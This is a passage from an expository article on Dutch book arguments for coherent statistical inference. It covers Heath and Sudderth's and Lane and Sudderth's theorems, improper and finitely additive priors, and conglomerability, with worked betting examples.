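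| The possible pieces of evidence form a partition | Learning "green" or "sphere" | None for conditionalizing as a general rule; Gallow shows that it can lead to a sure loss and that other plans are safe |
| Each piece of evidence has a positive prior credence | The exact bias of a coin | Rescorla: planned credences must satisfy Kolmogorov's integral condition, which fixes them except on a set of probability 0 |
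| The evidence is true and has a positive prior credence (both fail) | A navigator's mistaken exact distance | Rescorla: the integral condition again, for plans that preserve the agent's new certainties |
| A plan to bet after learning A is worth the same as a called-off bet given A | "If the die landed low, it landed on 2" | McNamara and Zhang: conditional conditionalization, which agrees with the ordinary rule for sentences without conditionals |

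## Betting after the data: coherent statistical inference

Every theorem so far assumes an agent who posts prices before the evidence arrives. A statistician may have no such prices because she trusts a model of how the data arise but has no prior opinion about the quantity she is studying. She may still report probabilities for that quantity once she has the data. Lane and Sudderth built on earlier work about when a gambler who bets only after seeing the data can exploit such reports.

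### Expected losses

The unknown quantity, or parameter, is θ, and the data are x. A model gives a probability distribution for x at each value of θ. An inference gives a distribution over θ for each x. For example, a medical test might have a probability of 0.8 of being right, whether or not the patient is ill. Here θ is "ill" or "healthy", and x is "positive" or "negative". A statistician might give illness a probability of 0.60 after a positive result and 0.40 after a negative one.

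Heath and Sudderth (1978), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, judge an inference by a betting game. A master of ceremonies picks θ by an unspecified method, draws x from the model, and shows x to a statistician and a gambler. The statistician acts as the bookie and posts odds on θ. The gambler places finitely many bets, and they settle up once the master of ceremonies reveals θ.

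In the example, the statistician prices a bet that the result is right at 0.60, whichever result she sees. The gambler therefore buys a ticket on "ill" after a positive result and a ticket on "healthy" after a negative one. These are his gains, with the model's probabilities in brackets.

| Patient | Positive result | Negative result | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | +0.40 (0.8) | −0.60 (0.2) | +0.20 |
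| Healthy | −0.60 (0.2) | +0.40 (0.8) | +0.20 |

In the general definition, A is any set of pairs (θ, x), and Aₓ is the set of parameter values that A pairs with x. After seeing x, the gambler buys b(x) tickets on Aₓ at the posted price q(Aₓ|x). A negative b(x) means he sells, and b must stay within fixed bounds. He gains b(x)[1 − q(Aₓ|x)] if θ is in Aₓ and loses b(x)q(Aₓ|x) if it isn't. His expected gain, E(θ), is the average over x under the model's probabilities at θ. Heath and Sudderth call an inference coherent if no finite package of these bets has a total expected gain that exceeds some fixed positive amount at every θ.

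The loss in this definition is an expectation at each parameter value, whereas Pettigrew's strong Dutch strategy requires an actual loss in every world. The gambler in the table loses 0.60 whenever the test is wrong. Bets placed only after the result couldn't guarantee him a gain either, because the statistician's prices after each result are probabilities, and by de Finetti's theorem such prices are safe from sure loss. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) makes the same point about posteriors from standard "default" priors, which are safe from sure loss for any one data set. The statistician's mistake is that her two reports imply different priors. Her 0.60 after a positive result would follow from a prior of 0.27 for illness, and her 0.40 after a negative result from a prior of 0.73.

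The expected loss becomes certain if she also takes bets before the test at the model's probabilities. The gambler first pays 0.20 for a ticket that pays 1 if the test is wrong. After the result, he buys his 0.60 ticket on the test being right. He has paid 0.80 and will collect 1 in all four cases. In any finite problem, he can do the same with earlier bets on the data that count only if θ has a particular value. Without those earlier bets, the gambler wins only in expectation. Eaton and Freedman (2004), in *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors*, report that some people consider betting after the data a small variation on de Finetti, while others consider it a major one and even "subversive".

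### Finite problems

David Freedman and Roger Purves introduced this kind of game in 1969, in *Bayes' method for bookies*, for problems with finitely many parameter values and finitely many possible data sets. They proved that unless the bookie's odds agree with the posteriors of some prior, the gambler can have a positive expected gain at every θ. Jerome Cornfield published a similar result the same year.

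The medical test shows why a prior appears even though nobody assumed one. Each package of bets can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the gambler's expected gains if the patient is ill and if the patient is healthy. If the prices for "ill" are 0.80 after a positive result and 0.20 after a negative one, a ticket on "ill" bought after a positive result is at (0.8 × 0.2, −0.2 × 0.8) = (0.16, −0.16). A ticket bought after a negative result is at the same point. Every package therefore lies on a single line through the origin, and none has two positive coordinates. The direction at right angles to this line is (1, 1), which becomes (0.5, 0.5) when rescaled to add up to 1. This is the prior from which 0.80 and 0.20 follow.

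At prices of 0.60 and 0.40, the two tickets correspond to the vectors (0.32, −0.12) and (0.12, −0.32). These vectors are not parallel, so the gambler can reach any point in the plane by combining them. Buying the first ticket and selling the second gives him (0.20, 0.20).

Quiring (1972), in *Coherent Odds and Bayesian Odds*, proves the finite theorem in this way and distinguishes two standards. If odds are unsafe only when the gambler can have a positive expected gain at every θ, the safe odds are those that come from a prior, which may give some parameter values probability 0. If odds are unsafe whenever he can have an expected gain at some θ and an expected loss at none, only odds from priors that are positive everywhere are safe. The difference resembles that between strong and weak Dutch strategies. Quiring also shows that the theorem holds when the bookie has to price only one event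 for each data set, as when a statistician reports a single interval and her confidence in it.

### Heath and Sudderth's theorem

Heath and Sudderth prove that, when there are infinitely many parameter values or data sets, an inference is coherent if and only if it is the posterior of some finitely additive prior. Coherence here is tested against finitely many bets, placed after the data and judged by expected gain. Their proof extends the geometric argument about the line and the direction at right angles to it.

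Each package of bets now gives an expected gain E, which is a function on the set of parameter values. The gambler can add, rescale and reverse packages, so these functions form a linear space F. Let N be the set of bounded functions that stay below some negative constant. If the inference is coherent, F and N share no members, because reversing a package whose expected gain is in N would give the gambler a sure expected profit.

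Both sets are convex, and N has interior points, since every function close enough to the constant −1 is also in N. A standard separation theorem then gives a linear rule that assigns a number to every bounded function and is at least 0 on F and at most 0 on N. Because it is at most 0 on N, it is at least 0 on every nonnegative function. After we rescale it to assign 1 to the constant function 1, the rule averages each function over θ with respect to some finitely additive probability π, which is the prior.

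Finally, F contains the negative of each of its members, so the average of every E must be exactly 0. For a single bet, this means that the model's probability of winning, averaged over θ with weights from π, equals the posted price, averaged over the data that π and the model predict. When this equality holds for every event and every way of varying the stakes with x, q is by definition a posterior of π. Separation does not guarantee that π also adds over infinite sequences of events.

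The proof of the converse is much like the one for bets made at one time. If q is a posterior of π, the expected gain of every package averages to 0 under π, so it cannot exceed a fixed positive amount at every θ.

The theorem therefore rules out any set of reports that could not all have come from a single prior, even if each looks sensible alone. It doesn't give statisticians a general method, though, because some finitely additive priors have no posterior. Heath and Sudderth (1989), in *Coherent Inference from Improper Priors and from Finitely Additive Priors*, give an example where this happens even though the model is countably additive.

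### When the prior must be countably additive

Lane and Sudderth (1983), in *Coherent and Continuous Inference*, found conditions that bring back an ordinary prior. Suppose that a small change in θ makes only a small change in the distribution of the data, and a small change in x makes only a small change in the posterior. Suppose also that the set of parameter values or the set of possible observations is compact, which for a set of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its end points. A coherent inference must then be the posterior of a proper, countably additive prior, "proper" meaning that its total probability is 1. (The theorem also requires the model and the posteriors to be countably additive, and both sets to be separable metric spaces, as ordinary sets of numbers are.)

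Ten tosses of a bent coin satisfy the conditions, since the chance of heads lies between 0 and 1 inclusive and there are only eleven possible counts. A statistician can avoid a sure expected loss here only by using posteriors from an ordinary prior. This demand is still weak. Suppose that after seeing three heads she becomes certain that the chance of heads is exactly 0.3, and that she treats every other count the same way. Her inference is coherent, because if the chance is in fact 0, she will see no heads and become certain of the truth, so the gambler gains nothing at that parameter value. Her posteriors come from a prior that gives probability 1/2 to a chance of 0 and 1/2 to a chance of 1. Under this prior, three heads have probability 0, so she may respond to them as she likes, just as Pettigrew's agents may respond as they like to evidence of probability 0.

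*Coherent and continuous inference* also relates coherence to strong inconsistency, which the statistician Mervyn Stone introduced in 1976. A model and an inference are strongly inconsistent if, for some bounded quantity, the model's expectation at every θ exceeds the inference's expectation at every x by at least a fixed amount. The medical test is an example, because the model gives a correct result probability 0.80 and the inference gives it 0.60. An inference is coherent exactly when it and the model are not strongly inconsistent.

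### A flat prior that is safe

Many measurements have no natural upper or lower limit, so neither set is compact. Statisticians who want a neutral prior in such cases often spread its weight evenly over the whole line. The total weight is then infinite, so the prior is improper and doesn't correspond to any credences. Bayes' formula may still give a sensible answer if we multiply the prior weight of each θ by the probability of the data at θ and rescale the results to add up to 1.

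Suppose x is a measurement of θ with a normally distributed error of mean 0 and variance 1. With a flat prior, the posterior for θ is normal with mean x and variance 1. Heath and Sudderth show that this inference is coherent, because the same posterior comes from a finitely additive prior that gives every bounded interval probability 0 and the whole line probability 1.

We can get the finitely additive prior by taking a suitable limit of uniform priors from −n to n as n grows. The posterior from such a uniform prior is close to the flat prior's unless x is near one of the ends, and the ends matter less as n grows. When n is 1,000, for example, moving the interval 3 units to the right adds 3 new units and removes 3 old ones, out of a length of 2,000. The argument works for any distribution of errors that doesn't depend on θ. It also extends to other amenable groups of transformations, which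 are groups with large sets that any fixed transformation barely changes in proportion to their size.

No countably additive prior has a posterior that matches the posted prices. The gambler can pay the posted price of 0.50 to bet that θ is below x when x is positive and above x when x is negative. His expected gain is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the absolute value of θ, which is 0.50 if θ is 0, about 0.16 if θ is 1 and about 0.02 if θ is 2. These gains are all positive, so their average under a countably additive prior would be positive, but it would have to be 0 if the prices were posterior probabilities. The average is 0 under the finitely additive prior, because that prior gives every bounded interval probability 0 and the expected gain is negligible outside a wide enough interval.

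So the gambler's expected gain is positive at every θ, and the inference counts as coherent only because that gain has no positive lower bound. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, would class the flat prior here as weakly inconsistent. Similarly, Charles Stein found that if θ has three or more coordinates, another estimate has smaller expected squared error at every θ than the obvious one, x itself. But Heath and Sudderth's results imply that no estimate can improve on x by a fixed amount at every θ.

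### A flat prior that loses

Heath and Sudderth also give a case in which a flat prior is unsafe. Suppose θ is a positive number, such as a length, and x is equally likely to lie anywhere from half of θ to one and a half times θ. With a flat prior on the positive numbers, the posterior probability that θ is at most x is log(3/2)/log 3, or about 0.369, for every x. But under the model, θ is at most x half the time, whatever θ is. If the gambler buys a ticket on "θ is at most x" for 0.369 whatever he sees, his expected gain is therefore 0.131 at every θ.

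The statistician might reply that her flat prior only approximates a proper one that is flat up to some large limit n. This reply works for any particular x, because the two posteriors are identical once n is above 2x. But however large n is, the proper prior gives a probability of about 0.45 to an x above n/2, where the limit does change the posterior. In the normal example, the corresponding probability shrinks to 0.

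Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié prove that no choice of proper prior avoids this problem. When an improper prior leads to strong inconsistency, its posteriors differ from those of any proper prior by at least a fixed amount, averaged over the data that the proper prior predicts. This happens here because the posterior probabilities of "θ is at most x" under any proper prior must average 0.5, the probability the model gives, while the flat prior always gives 0.369. The usual way to justify an improper prior is to check that the approximation works for each x separately, but this check cannot detect the loss.

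A different improper prior fixes the problem in this example. If the weight at θ is proportional to 1/θ, which is flat on a logarithmic scale, the price of the ticket becomes 0.50. This prior stays the same when the unit of length changes, and changes of unit form an amenable group, so its posterior is coherent by Heath and Sudderth's theorem.

When the group is not amenable, a prior that respects the problem's symmetry may not help. Stone's Flatland paradox is equivalent to the following puzzle. A walker starts at an unknown junction θ on an endless network with four roads at every junction and no loops. She leaves by a road chosen at random, and a statistician sees her arrive at the next junction, x. Of the four junctions next to x, one is nearer to the centre and three are farther out. (If x is the centre itself, all four are.) A flat prior over junctions makes the four equally likely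 starting points, so the statistician's probability that her last step was towards the centre is at least 0.75. But from any θ, at most one of the four roads leads towards the centre, so the probability of such a step given θ is at most 0.25. The gambler sells tickets on "towards the centre" for at least 0.75 and has an expected gain of at least 0.50. Cutting the prior off at a large distance n again does not help, because about two-thirds of the junctions within n steps of the centre are exactly n steps away.

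### A standard objective prior that loses

The same trouble affects a prior that Harold Jeffreys proposed for several measurements that vary together. Textbooks by George Box and George Tiao and by Seymour Geisser suggest using it in practice. The data are n independent observations, each a list of p normally distributed measurements with mean 0. The unknown parameter is their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each measurement varies and how they vary together. The Jeffreys prior gives Σ a weight proportional to 1/|Σ|^((p+1)/2), where |Σ| is the determinant. It is the only prior, up to a constant factor, that linear changes of the measurements leave unchanged. When p is greater than 1, these changes form a group that is not amenable.

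Morris Eaton and William Sudderth proved in 1993 that predictions from this prior are open to a sure expected loss. Eaton and Freedman later found a simpler proof that uses only one of the measurements. Let Z₁ be the first measurement in the next observation, and let S₁₁ be the sum of the squares of the first measurements so far. The gambler bets on the ratio T = Z₁/√S₁₁. Under the model, √n × T has Student's t-distribution with n degrees of freedom, whatever Σ is. Under the forecast from the Jeffreys prior, √(n − p + 1) × T has the t-distribution with n − p + 1 degrees of freedom, whatever the data are. If p is above 1, the two distributions of T differ, so some event has a different probability under each.

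For example, suppose a statistician takes two measurements from each of three patients, so that n is 3 and p is 2. If the patients' first measurements are 1, −2 and 2, then S₁₁ is 9, and the gambler bets that the next patient's first measurement will lie between −3 and 3. For other data, he replaces 3 with √S₁₁. The statistician's price is the probability that a t-variable with 2 degrees of freedom lies within √2 of 0, which is 0.707. Under the model, the probability of winning is the probability that a t-variable with 3 degrees of freedom lies within √3 of 0, which is 0.818. The gambler's expected gain is therefore 0.111 for every Σ, although he loses his 0.707 whenever the measurement falls outside the range.

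The bet does not depend on the second measurement. If the statistician had not recorded it, p would be 1, the two distributions would agree, and she would have charged 0.818. Her supposedly uninformative prior on the covariance matrix has lowered her confidence about the first measurement only because she also took a second.

Dropping the prior and treating the observed variation as the true covariance matrix is no safer. For the same three patients, this prices the event at 0.917. The gambler now sells the ticket, with an expected gain of about 0.10.

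Eaton (2008), in *Dutch book in simple multivariate normal prediction*, shows how to exploit a family of such forecasts by comparing them with a coherent one. The coherent forecast comes from a different improper prior, based on a smaller, amenable group of transformations. These transformations can rescale each measurement and add to it multiples of those earlier in the list, but not later ones. Any other forecast that respects these transformations and has a probability density is open to a sure expected loss. After seeing the data, the gambler buys a ticket on the set of outcomes to which the forecast gives a lower density than the coherent one does. His expected gain is the difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts give this set.

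For the three patients, the bet on the first measurement has a price of 0.818 under the coherent forecast, as the model requires. But the forecast depends on the order in which the statistician lists the two measurements. Reversing the order gives a different forecast that is also coherent, and neither the data nor the model determines which measurement should come first.

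## The Lane and Sudderth theorem on sequential prediction

Lane and Sudderth's 1985 theorem concerns an agent who predicts things that will eventually be observed, and who takes bets both before and after the first observation. She is incoherent only if she loses money in every outcome. This condition requires no statistical model or unknown parameter, whereas a sure expected loss is an average calculated from a model at each value of a parameter.

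According to *Conformal Prediction == Bayes?* (2025), Lane and Sudderth showed in *Coherent Predictive Inference* (1984) that certain rules, which predict only how the next observation will rank among the earlier ones, cannot come from the usual countably additive models. Their 1985 theorem requires only finite additivity, so its assumptions do not exclude such rules.

### The theorem

The agent will observe a quantity x and then another, y. Each can take values in any set, so y could be a single number or the whole sequence of observations after x. Before seeing x, the agent posts a price P(A) for every set A of pairs (x, y). She also announces a function q that gives, for each possible x, the prices q(x) she will post for sets of values of y. Each q(x) is a finitely additive probability, so her later prices are coherent on their own.

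The gambler places finitely many bets at the prices P, sees x, and then places finitely many more at the prices q(x). His later bets may depend on x. The agent suffers a sure loss if she loses at least some fixed positive amount for every possible pair (x, y).

To state the condition, let Aₓ be the set of values of y that A pairs with x, and let P₀ be the agent's prices for x alone (the marginal of P). She avoids a sure loss if and only if

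- P is a finitely additive probability, and
- for every set A of pairs, P(A) = ∫ q(x)(Aₓ) P₀(dx).

The integral is the average of the prices she will post for A after seeing x, weighted by her present prices for x. We can calculate it without countable additivity by dividing the later prices into narrow bands, multiplying the lowest price in each band by the probability that x leads to a price in that band, and adding the results. If the bands are 0.01 wide, the total is within 0.01 of the average.

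### What the averaging condition requires

If A does not restrict x, the condition becomes the martingale condition, which requires the agent's present forecast for y to equal the average of the forecasts she will make after seeing x. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* that if this condition fails, no joint distribution can match her present forecasts for x and y as well as her updated forecasts for y.

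Lane and Sudderth require more than this, because A can also restrict x. In the barometer example, the agent's credence in rain was 0.6, and conditionalizing would have changed it to 0.8 if the barometer fell and 0.4 if it didn't. Suppose she plans to post 0.7 and 0.5 instead. The barometer is equally likely to fall or not, so these prices still average 0.6. But her later prices for the event that the barometer falls and it rains average 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, while her present price for it is 0.40.

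This example shows how the theorem yields Bayesian updating. Let x₀ be a value with positive probability, let B be any set of values of y, and let A be the event that x is x₀ and y is in B. Then Aₓ is B when x is x₀ and is empty otherwise. The later price for A is therefore q(x₀)(B) if x₀ turns up and 0 if it doesn't, so the condition becomes

P(x = x₀ and y in B) = q(x₀)(B) × P₀(x₀).

Dividing by P₀(x₀) gives the formula for conditionalizing. So if x has finitely many possible values, all with positive probability, the agent is coherent exactly when P is a probability and she conditionalizes, as in Lewis's theorem.

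When single values of x have probability 0, we can replace x₀ with a set G of values. The condition then becomes

P(x in G and y in B) = ∫ q(x)(B) P₀(dx), taken over G.

If G has positive probability, the agent's later prices for B, averaged over G, must equal the ordinary conditional probability of B given that x is in G. Rescorla's theorem uses the same integral condition for countably additive credences. Neither theorem determines the price at any single value of x that has probability 0.

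Probabilities that are only finitely additive allow even more freedom. Suppose x is the winning number in a fair lottery over the positive whole numbers, and y is the result of a fair coin toss. The agent prices heads at 0.50 today but plans to post 0.50 + 0.40/x once she learns x, which is 0.90 if x is 1 and 0.54 if x is 10. Her later price will be too high whatever the number is. Yet she satisfies the averaging condition, because her average error is 0. For any positive amount, only finitely many numbers make the error 0.40/x larger than that amount, and together those numbers have probability 0. The gambler can buy a ticket on heads from her for 0.50 and sell it back for 0.50 + 0.40/x. She loses something in every outcome, but this isn't a sure loss in the theorem's sense because the amount can be arbitrarily small. If her probabilities for x were countably additive, the average error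 would be positive and she would violate the condition.

Requiring the price of B to change continuously with x removes much of this freedom when x ranges over an interval. If every small interval around each value of x has positive probability, the averages over smaller and smaller intervals fix the price at every x. In the bent-coin example, this rules out a plan to post a price of x for heads at every x except 0.3, where the price is 0.90. Lane and Sudderth's 1983 theorem uses continuity in a similar way.

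### Both directions of the proof

De Finetti's theorem gives the first condition, since a gambler who bets only before seeing x can exploit any P that is not a finitely additive probability. Heath and Sudderth (1972) generalized this theorem in *On a Theorem of De Finetti, Oddsmaking, and Game Theory* and used the result to generalize von Neumann's theorem that certain two-person games have a value.

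Suppose next that P is a probability but the averaging condition fails for some A. Let f(x) be the price the agent will post for A after seeing x, and let m be the average of f(x). If P(A) is above m, the gambler sells her a ticket on A today for P(A) and will buy it back for f(x). He gains P(A) − f(x) on the two trades, which may be negative for some x, so he needs a hedge.

He gets one by dividing the possible values of f(x) into bands of width δ. Today he buys a contract from the agent that pays s(x), the lowest price in the band that contains f(x). This is a finite package of ordinary tickets on x, one for each band, and it costs him at most m. His total gain is

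P(A) − f(x) + s(x) − (the cost of the contract).

Since f(x) exceeds s(x) by at most δ, his gain is at least P(A) − m − δ in every outcome. If P(A) is above m, he can choose δ small enough to make this bound positive. If P(A) is below m, he reverses every deal.

The gambler can use this strategy against the agent who planned to post x² for heads after learning a coin's bias x. Her present price is 1/2, and her later prices average 1/3. With ten bands of width 0.1, the gambler is certain to gain at least 1/2 − 1/3 − 0.1, or about 0.067. With a hundred bands, the guaranteed gain rises to about 0.157. The contract used against her earlier, which paid exactly x − x², guaranteed a gain of 1/6.

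For the other direction, suppose that both conditions hold but the gambler has a scheme that gains at least ε in every outcome. Fix a value of x. At the prices q(x), his later bets have an expected gain of 0, however large they are, so his earlier bets must have an expected gain of at least ε at those prices. Since this holds for every x, the average over x is also at least ε. But by the averaging condition, this average equals the expected gain of the earlier bets at the prices P, which is 0, so no such scheme exists.

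The gambler makes finitely many bets before seeing x, so their expected gain is a finite sum of terms to which the averaging condition applies. The argument therefore never requires adding infinitely many probabilities.

### Strategic and conglomerable probabilities

The word "strategic" in Lane and Sudderth's title comes from the theory of gambling that Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage set out in a 1965 book. They specified a distribution for the first observation, then a distribution for the second given each possible first, and so on. A joint probability P is strategic if it can be built this way, by averaging a family of later distributions q(x) over the first observation. Coherent predictions are strategic because they satisfy this averaging condition. Petturiti and Vantaggi (2016), in *Envelopes of conditional probabilities extending a strategy and a prior probability*, call the family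 of later distributions a "strategy" and require each distribution to assign probability 1 to the observation on which it depends.

Conglomerability looks like a weaker demand. In *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) call an agent's expectations conglomerable in a partition if her present expectation of each quantity lies within the range of her expectations conditional on the members of the partition. For example, she violates this condition if she values a contract at 4 now but would value it at between 2 and 3 whatever she observed.

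Checking this for events alone isn't enough. The agent who plans to post 0.7 and 0.5 for rain passes the test for every event about the barometer and the weather, but she fails it for a contract that pays its holder 0.30 if the barometer falls and it rains, and costs the holder 0.70 if the barometer falls and it is dry. After either observation she will value the contract at 0, because 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.3 × 0.70. Today she values it at 0.4 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.05, which is outside the range of her later values.

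Dubins proved in 1975 that if the test covers all bounded payoffs, it is equivalent to the averaging condition. The averaging condition implies the test because an average lies within the range of the numbers averaged. For the converse, let W be any bounded payoff, and let V be the value the agent will put on W once she has seen x. After any observation, she will expect W − V to be 0. If her expectations are conglomerable, she must also expect it to be 0 now, so her present value for W is the average of her later ones.

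### Two whole numbers

Suppose an agent will see two positive whole numbers, first x and then y, and regards all pairs as equally likely. A countably additive probability can't represent this opinion, but a finitely additive one can. We start with a uniform distribution over the pairs in which both numbers are at most n. The probability that y is greater than x is (n − 1)/(2n), which is 0.45 when n is 10 and 0.4995 when n is 1,000. Given that x is 7, the probability that y is greater is (n − 7)/n, which is 0.30 when n is 10 and 0.993 when n is 1,000. As n grows, the first probability approaches 1/2 and the second approaches 1. The second limit is the same for every value of x.

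Some finitely additive probability agrees with all these limits. An agent who adopts it posts a price of 0.50 today for a ticket on "y is greater than x". After seeing x, whatever it is, she will post 1, because only finitely many values of y are less than or equal to x. The gambler buys the ticket from her today for 0.50 and sells it back to her for 1 once they have seen x.

| Outcome | Ticket sold today for 0.50 | Ticket bought back for 1 | Net |
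|---|---|---|---|
| y is greater than x | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| y is not greater than x | +0.50 | −1 | −0.50 |

The agent's present price is outside the range of her later prices, which are all 1, so her probabilities are not conglomerable in the partition of possible values of x.

No finite set of called-off bets can exploit her in this way. Suppose the gambler buys the same ticket today and also sells her, for 1 each, a called-off ticket on "y is greater than x" for each value of x from 1 to 1,000. If x is at most 1,000, she loses 0.50. If x is larger, he refunds the price of every called-off ticket, and she has sold a ticket for 0.50 that may turn out worthless. She gives probability 1 to x being larger, so the called-off bets hardly matter to her.

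If the agent sees y first, she will then post 0 for "y is greater than x", because only finitely many values of x are smaller than any given y. The gambler sells her the ticket today for 0.50 and buys it back for nothing, so she again loses 0.50 in every outcome. Posting 1 today would protect her if x came first, but she would lose 1 if y came first. The reverse is true of posting 0. With these later opinions, no present price is safe for both orders of observation.

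Including negative numbers does not help, because the same thing happens with the event that y is farther from zero than x. This happens because finitely additive averages can depend on the order in which we take them. If we average over y for each fixed x and then over x, "y is greater than x" has probability 1, but if we average over x first, it has probability 0. With a countably additive joint probability, the two calculations would agree.

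### When conditionalizing leads to a loss

The problem can arise even when every observation has positive probability, as in an example due to Dubins that Schervish and colleagues give. It therefore can't always be blamed on the prices for conditions that the agent never expected to arise, as one might do in the two-number example, where each value of x has probability 0.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in secret. If it lands heads, he draws a positive whole number j, with probability 1/2 for j = 1, 1/4 for j = 2, 1/8 for j = 3, and so on. If it lands tails, he draws j from a fair lottery over all the positive whole numbers. The agent sees j and then bets on how the coin landed. The probability of heads and j = 3, for instance, is 1/16, while the probability of tails and j = 3 is 0. If she conditionalizes on j = 3, she becomes certain of heads, and the same is true for every other value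 of j.

Her price for heads is therefore 0.50 today and will be 1 tomorrow, so she loses 0.50 to the gambler however the coin landed. Her prices today are a finitely additive probability and she conditionalizes in every case, which would be enough to protect her in Pettigrew's finite setting. In Lane and Sudderth's setting, she can avoid a sure loss only by changing today's prices. The theorem requires her to conditionalize on every value of j, because each has positive probability, but her later prices then average 1 instead of 0.50.

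If the lottery has only 1,000 tickets, an agent who sees a number from 10 to 1,000 favours tails, because each of those numbers is more likely to come from the lottery than from the other distribution. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, she favours the correct side more than 99 per cent of the time. With infinitely many tickets, she is certain of heads every time and is wrong whenever the coin lands tails. As the number of tickets grows, the probabilities for each j approach those of the infinite lottery, but the agent's overall record does not. The flat prior that lost money in the previous section failed in the same way, since proper priors matched it for each x separately but not overall.

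Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, establish how far conglomerability can fail. Every finitely additive probability is a unique mixture of a countably additive probability and a purely finitely additive one, such as the fair lottery. The largest possible failure equals the weight on the purely finitely additive part. In the coin example this weight is 0.5, and the agent's present price is 0.5 below her later ones, so the failure reaches this maximum. If the probability of tails were 0.1, her price for heads would start at 0.90 and she would lose 0.10.

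### Bets for infinitely many observations

The gambler in these examples makes only two trades, but he must plan what to do for each of infinitely many possible observations. People disagree about whether such a plan should count against the agent.

De Finetti's criterion, which Eugenio Regazzini, Patrizia Berti and Pietro Rigo have developed for statistical inference, allows only finite sets of bets. In the version that Petturiti and Vantaggi set out, the gambler chooses finitely many called-off bets at the posted prices. The agent is coherent if no such set makes her lose in every outcome in which at least one of the bets is still on. This restricts her prices even for bets conditional on events with probability 0. If she gives "x is 3" probability 0, she still may not post 0.70 each for "y is even" and "y is odd" given that x is 3, because she would lose whenever those bets were on.

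In *Locally Coherent Rates of Exchange*, Armstrong and Sudderth (1985) reach an equivalent standard by imagining a bookie who trades tickets on one event for tickets on another. The bookie is locally coherent if no finite package of exchanges loses money in every outcome that involves one of the events. They prove that the locally coherent rates on an algebra of events correspond exactly to finitely additive conditional probabilities. The opinions in the two-number example fail the other standard that Sudderth helped to develop, but they are locally coherent. This is because all of them, including the opposite opinions for the two orders of observation, come from the same sequence of uniform distributions.

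The narrower criterion barely restricts how present forecasts relate to later ones. Petturiti and Vantaggi cite a theorem of Dubins that any finitely additive prior for x is coherent with any strategy, and they give a formula for the range of joint probabilities consistent with a given prior and strategy. The agent from the earlier example thinks that a coin's bias x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and she will post x for heads after learning it. Lane and Sudderth's standard requires her to post 0.50 for heads today, but by Petturiti and Vantaggi's formula she may post any price from 0 to 1. Even 0.99 is coherent under the narrower criterion, because a gambler with finitely many called-off bets can cover only finitely many exact values of x, and the bias will almost certainly be some other value.

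A price of 0.99 seems plainly wrong, which is a strong reason to require more than the narrower criterion does. Defenders of that criterion can agree and still deny that the missing requirement is a matter of coherence. Petturiti and Vantaggi call the averaging condition "disintegrability" and treat it as a further property that an agent's probabilities may or may not have. Similarly, Berti, Regazzini and Rigo (1991), in *Coherent Statistical Inference and Bayes Theorem*, give conditions under which a generalized form of Bayes' theorem produces a coherent inference, and further conditions under which the inference is also coherent in the sense of Heath, Lane and Sudderth. The two standards give the same answer when x has at most countably many possible values and its prior is countably additive. In that case only one joint probability is consistent with the prior and the strategy.

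The best argument for Lane and Sudderth's standard is that the gambler never has to settle infinitely many bets. Against the agent with two whole numbers, he buys one ticket today and sells it back tomorrow, whereas to exploit an agent who prices every ticket in a fair lottery at 0, he must collect a ticket on every number before the draw. De Finetti's practical reasons for considering only small packages of bets don't obviously apply to buying and reselling a single ticket.

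The reply is that the two cases are more similar than they look. Skyrms showed that conditionalizers are safe by replacing each of the gambler's later bets with a called-off bet made today. The same replacement here turns the plan into an infinite package of called-off bets, one for each x, all but one of which are refunded. In the lottery, too, all but one of the infinitely many tickets are worthless. Someone who allows one package but forbids the other needs a reason.

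Squared error gives such a reason. In the secret coin toss, the agent's forecasts for heads are 0.50 and then 1, so her total squared error is 0.25 if the coin landed heads and 1.25 if it landed tails. If she had forecast 0.75 on both days, her total would have been lower either way, at 0.125 for heads or 1.125 for tails. Schervish and colleagues prove that such an improvement exists whenever an agent's conditional forecasts fail to be conglomerable in a countable partition, as long as the scores for the later forecasts do not become negligible for some observations. But they find no such improvement for the lottery. An agent who forecasts 0 for every ticket has a total squared error of 1, whichever number wins. If she raised her forecast for ticket 7 to 0.1, her total would fall to 0.81 if 7 won and rise to 1.01 if any other number won. No other set of forecasts does better for every winning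 number. Accuracy therefore distinguishes the coin toss from the lottery, as Lane and Sudderth do.

Brunk (1991), in *Fully Coherent Inference*, also strengthens the standard by counting smaller gains against an inference. He considers inferences about a parameter and allows priors whose total weight is infinite. He proves that when the prior and posterior are suitably matched, a gambler's expected gain that is never negative must be 0, except on a set of parameter values with no prior weight. Heath, Lane and Sudderth object only to gains that stay above some positive amount. A rule like Brunk's for predictions, with a prior that gives every whole number a weight of 1, would count against the agent whose price for heads was too high by 0.40/x.

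Schervish and colleagues also show that, if we accept infinite plans in general, an agent whose expectations are not conglomerable in a countable partition can be made to lose for sure by combining one ordinary bet with a called-off bet for each member of the partition. If her present expectations are averages of her conditional ones, no such combination of bets can produce a sure loss. Countably additive probabilities are conglomerable in every countable partition, but every merely finitely additive probability fails to be conglomerable in at least one. An agent can therefore be safe from these sure losses, whichever countable partition her evidence comes from, only if her probabilities are countably additive, which de Finetti refused to require.

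Savage's postulates for rational choice yield probabilities that are finitely but not countably additive. In *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, Stinchcombe (1997) proposes treating these as incomplete descriptions of countably additive probabilities on a larger set of possibilities. In the two-number example, the larger set would include values of x beyond all the ordinary whole numbers, and those values would have all the probability. The gambler's plan covers only ordinary values of x, so his profit would no longer be certain.

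Lane and Sudderth do not need to go this far, because their agent knows that she will see x before y. She has to satisfy the averaging condition only for the partition of possible values of x, and many probabilities that are only finitely additive satisfy it. An agent who posts 1 for "y is greater than x" can be safe from sure loss, but only if she is sure that she will not see y first.

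## Prediction rules that start without a prior

Lane and Sudderth's 1985 theorem applies to an agent who posts both odds on two observations together and forecasts for the second given the first. Many forecasters have only a rule for predicting the next observation from those they have already seen, with no prior and no opinion about the data as a whole.

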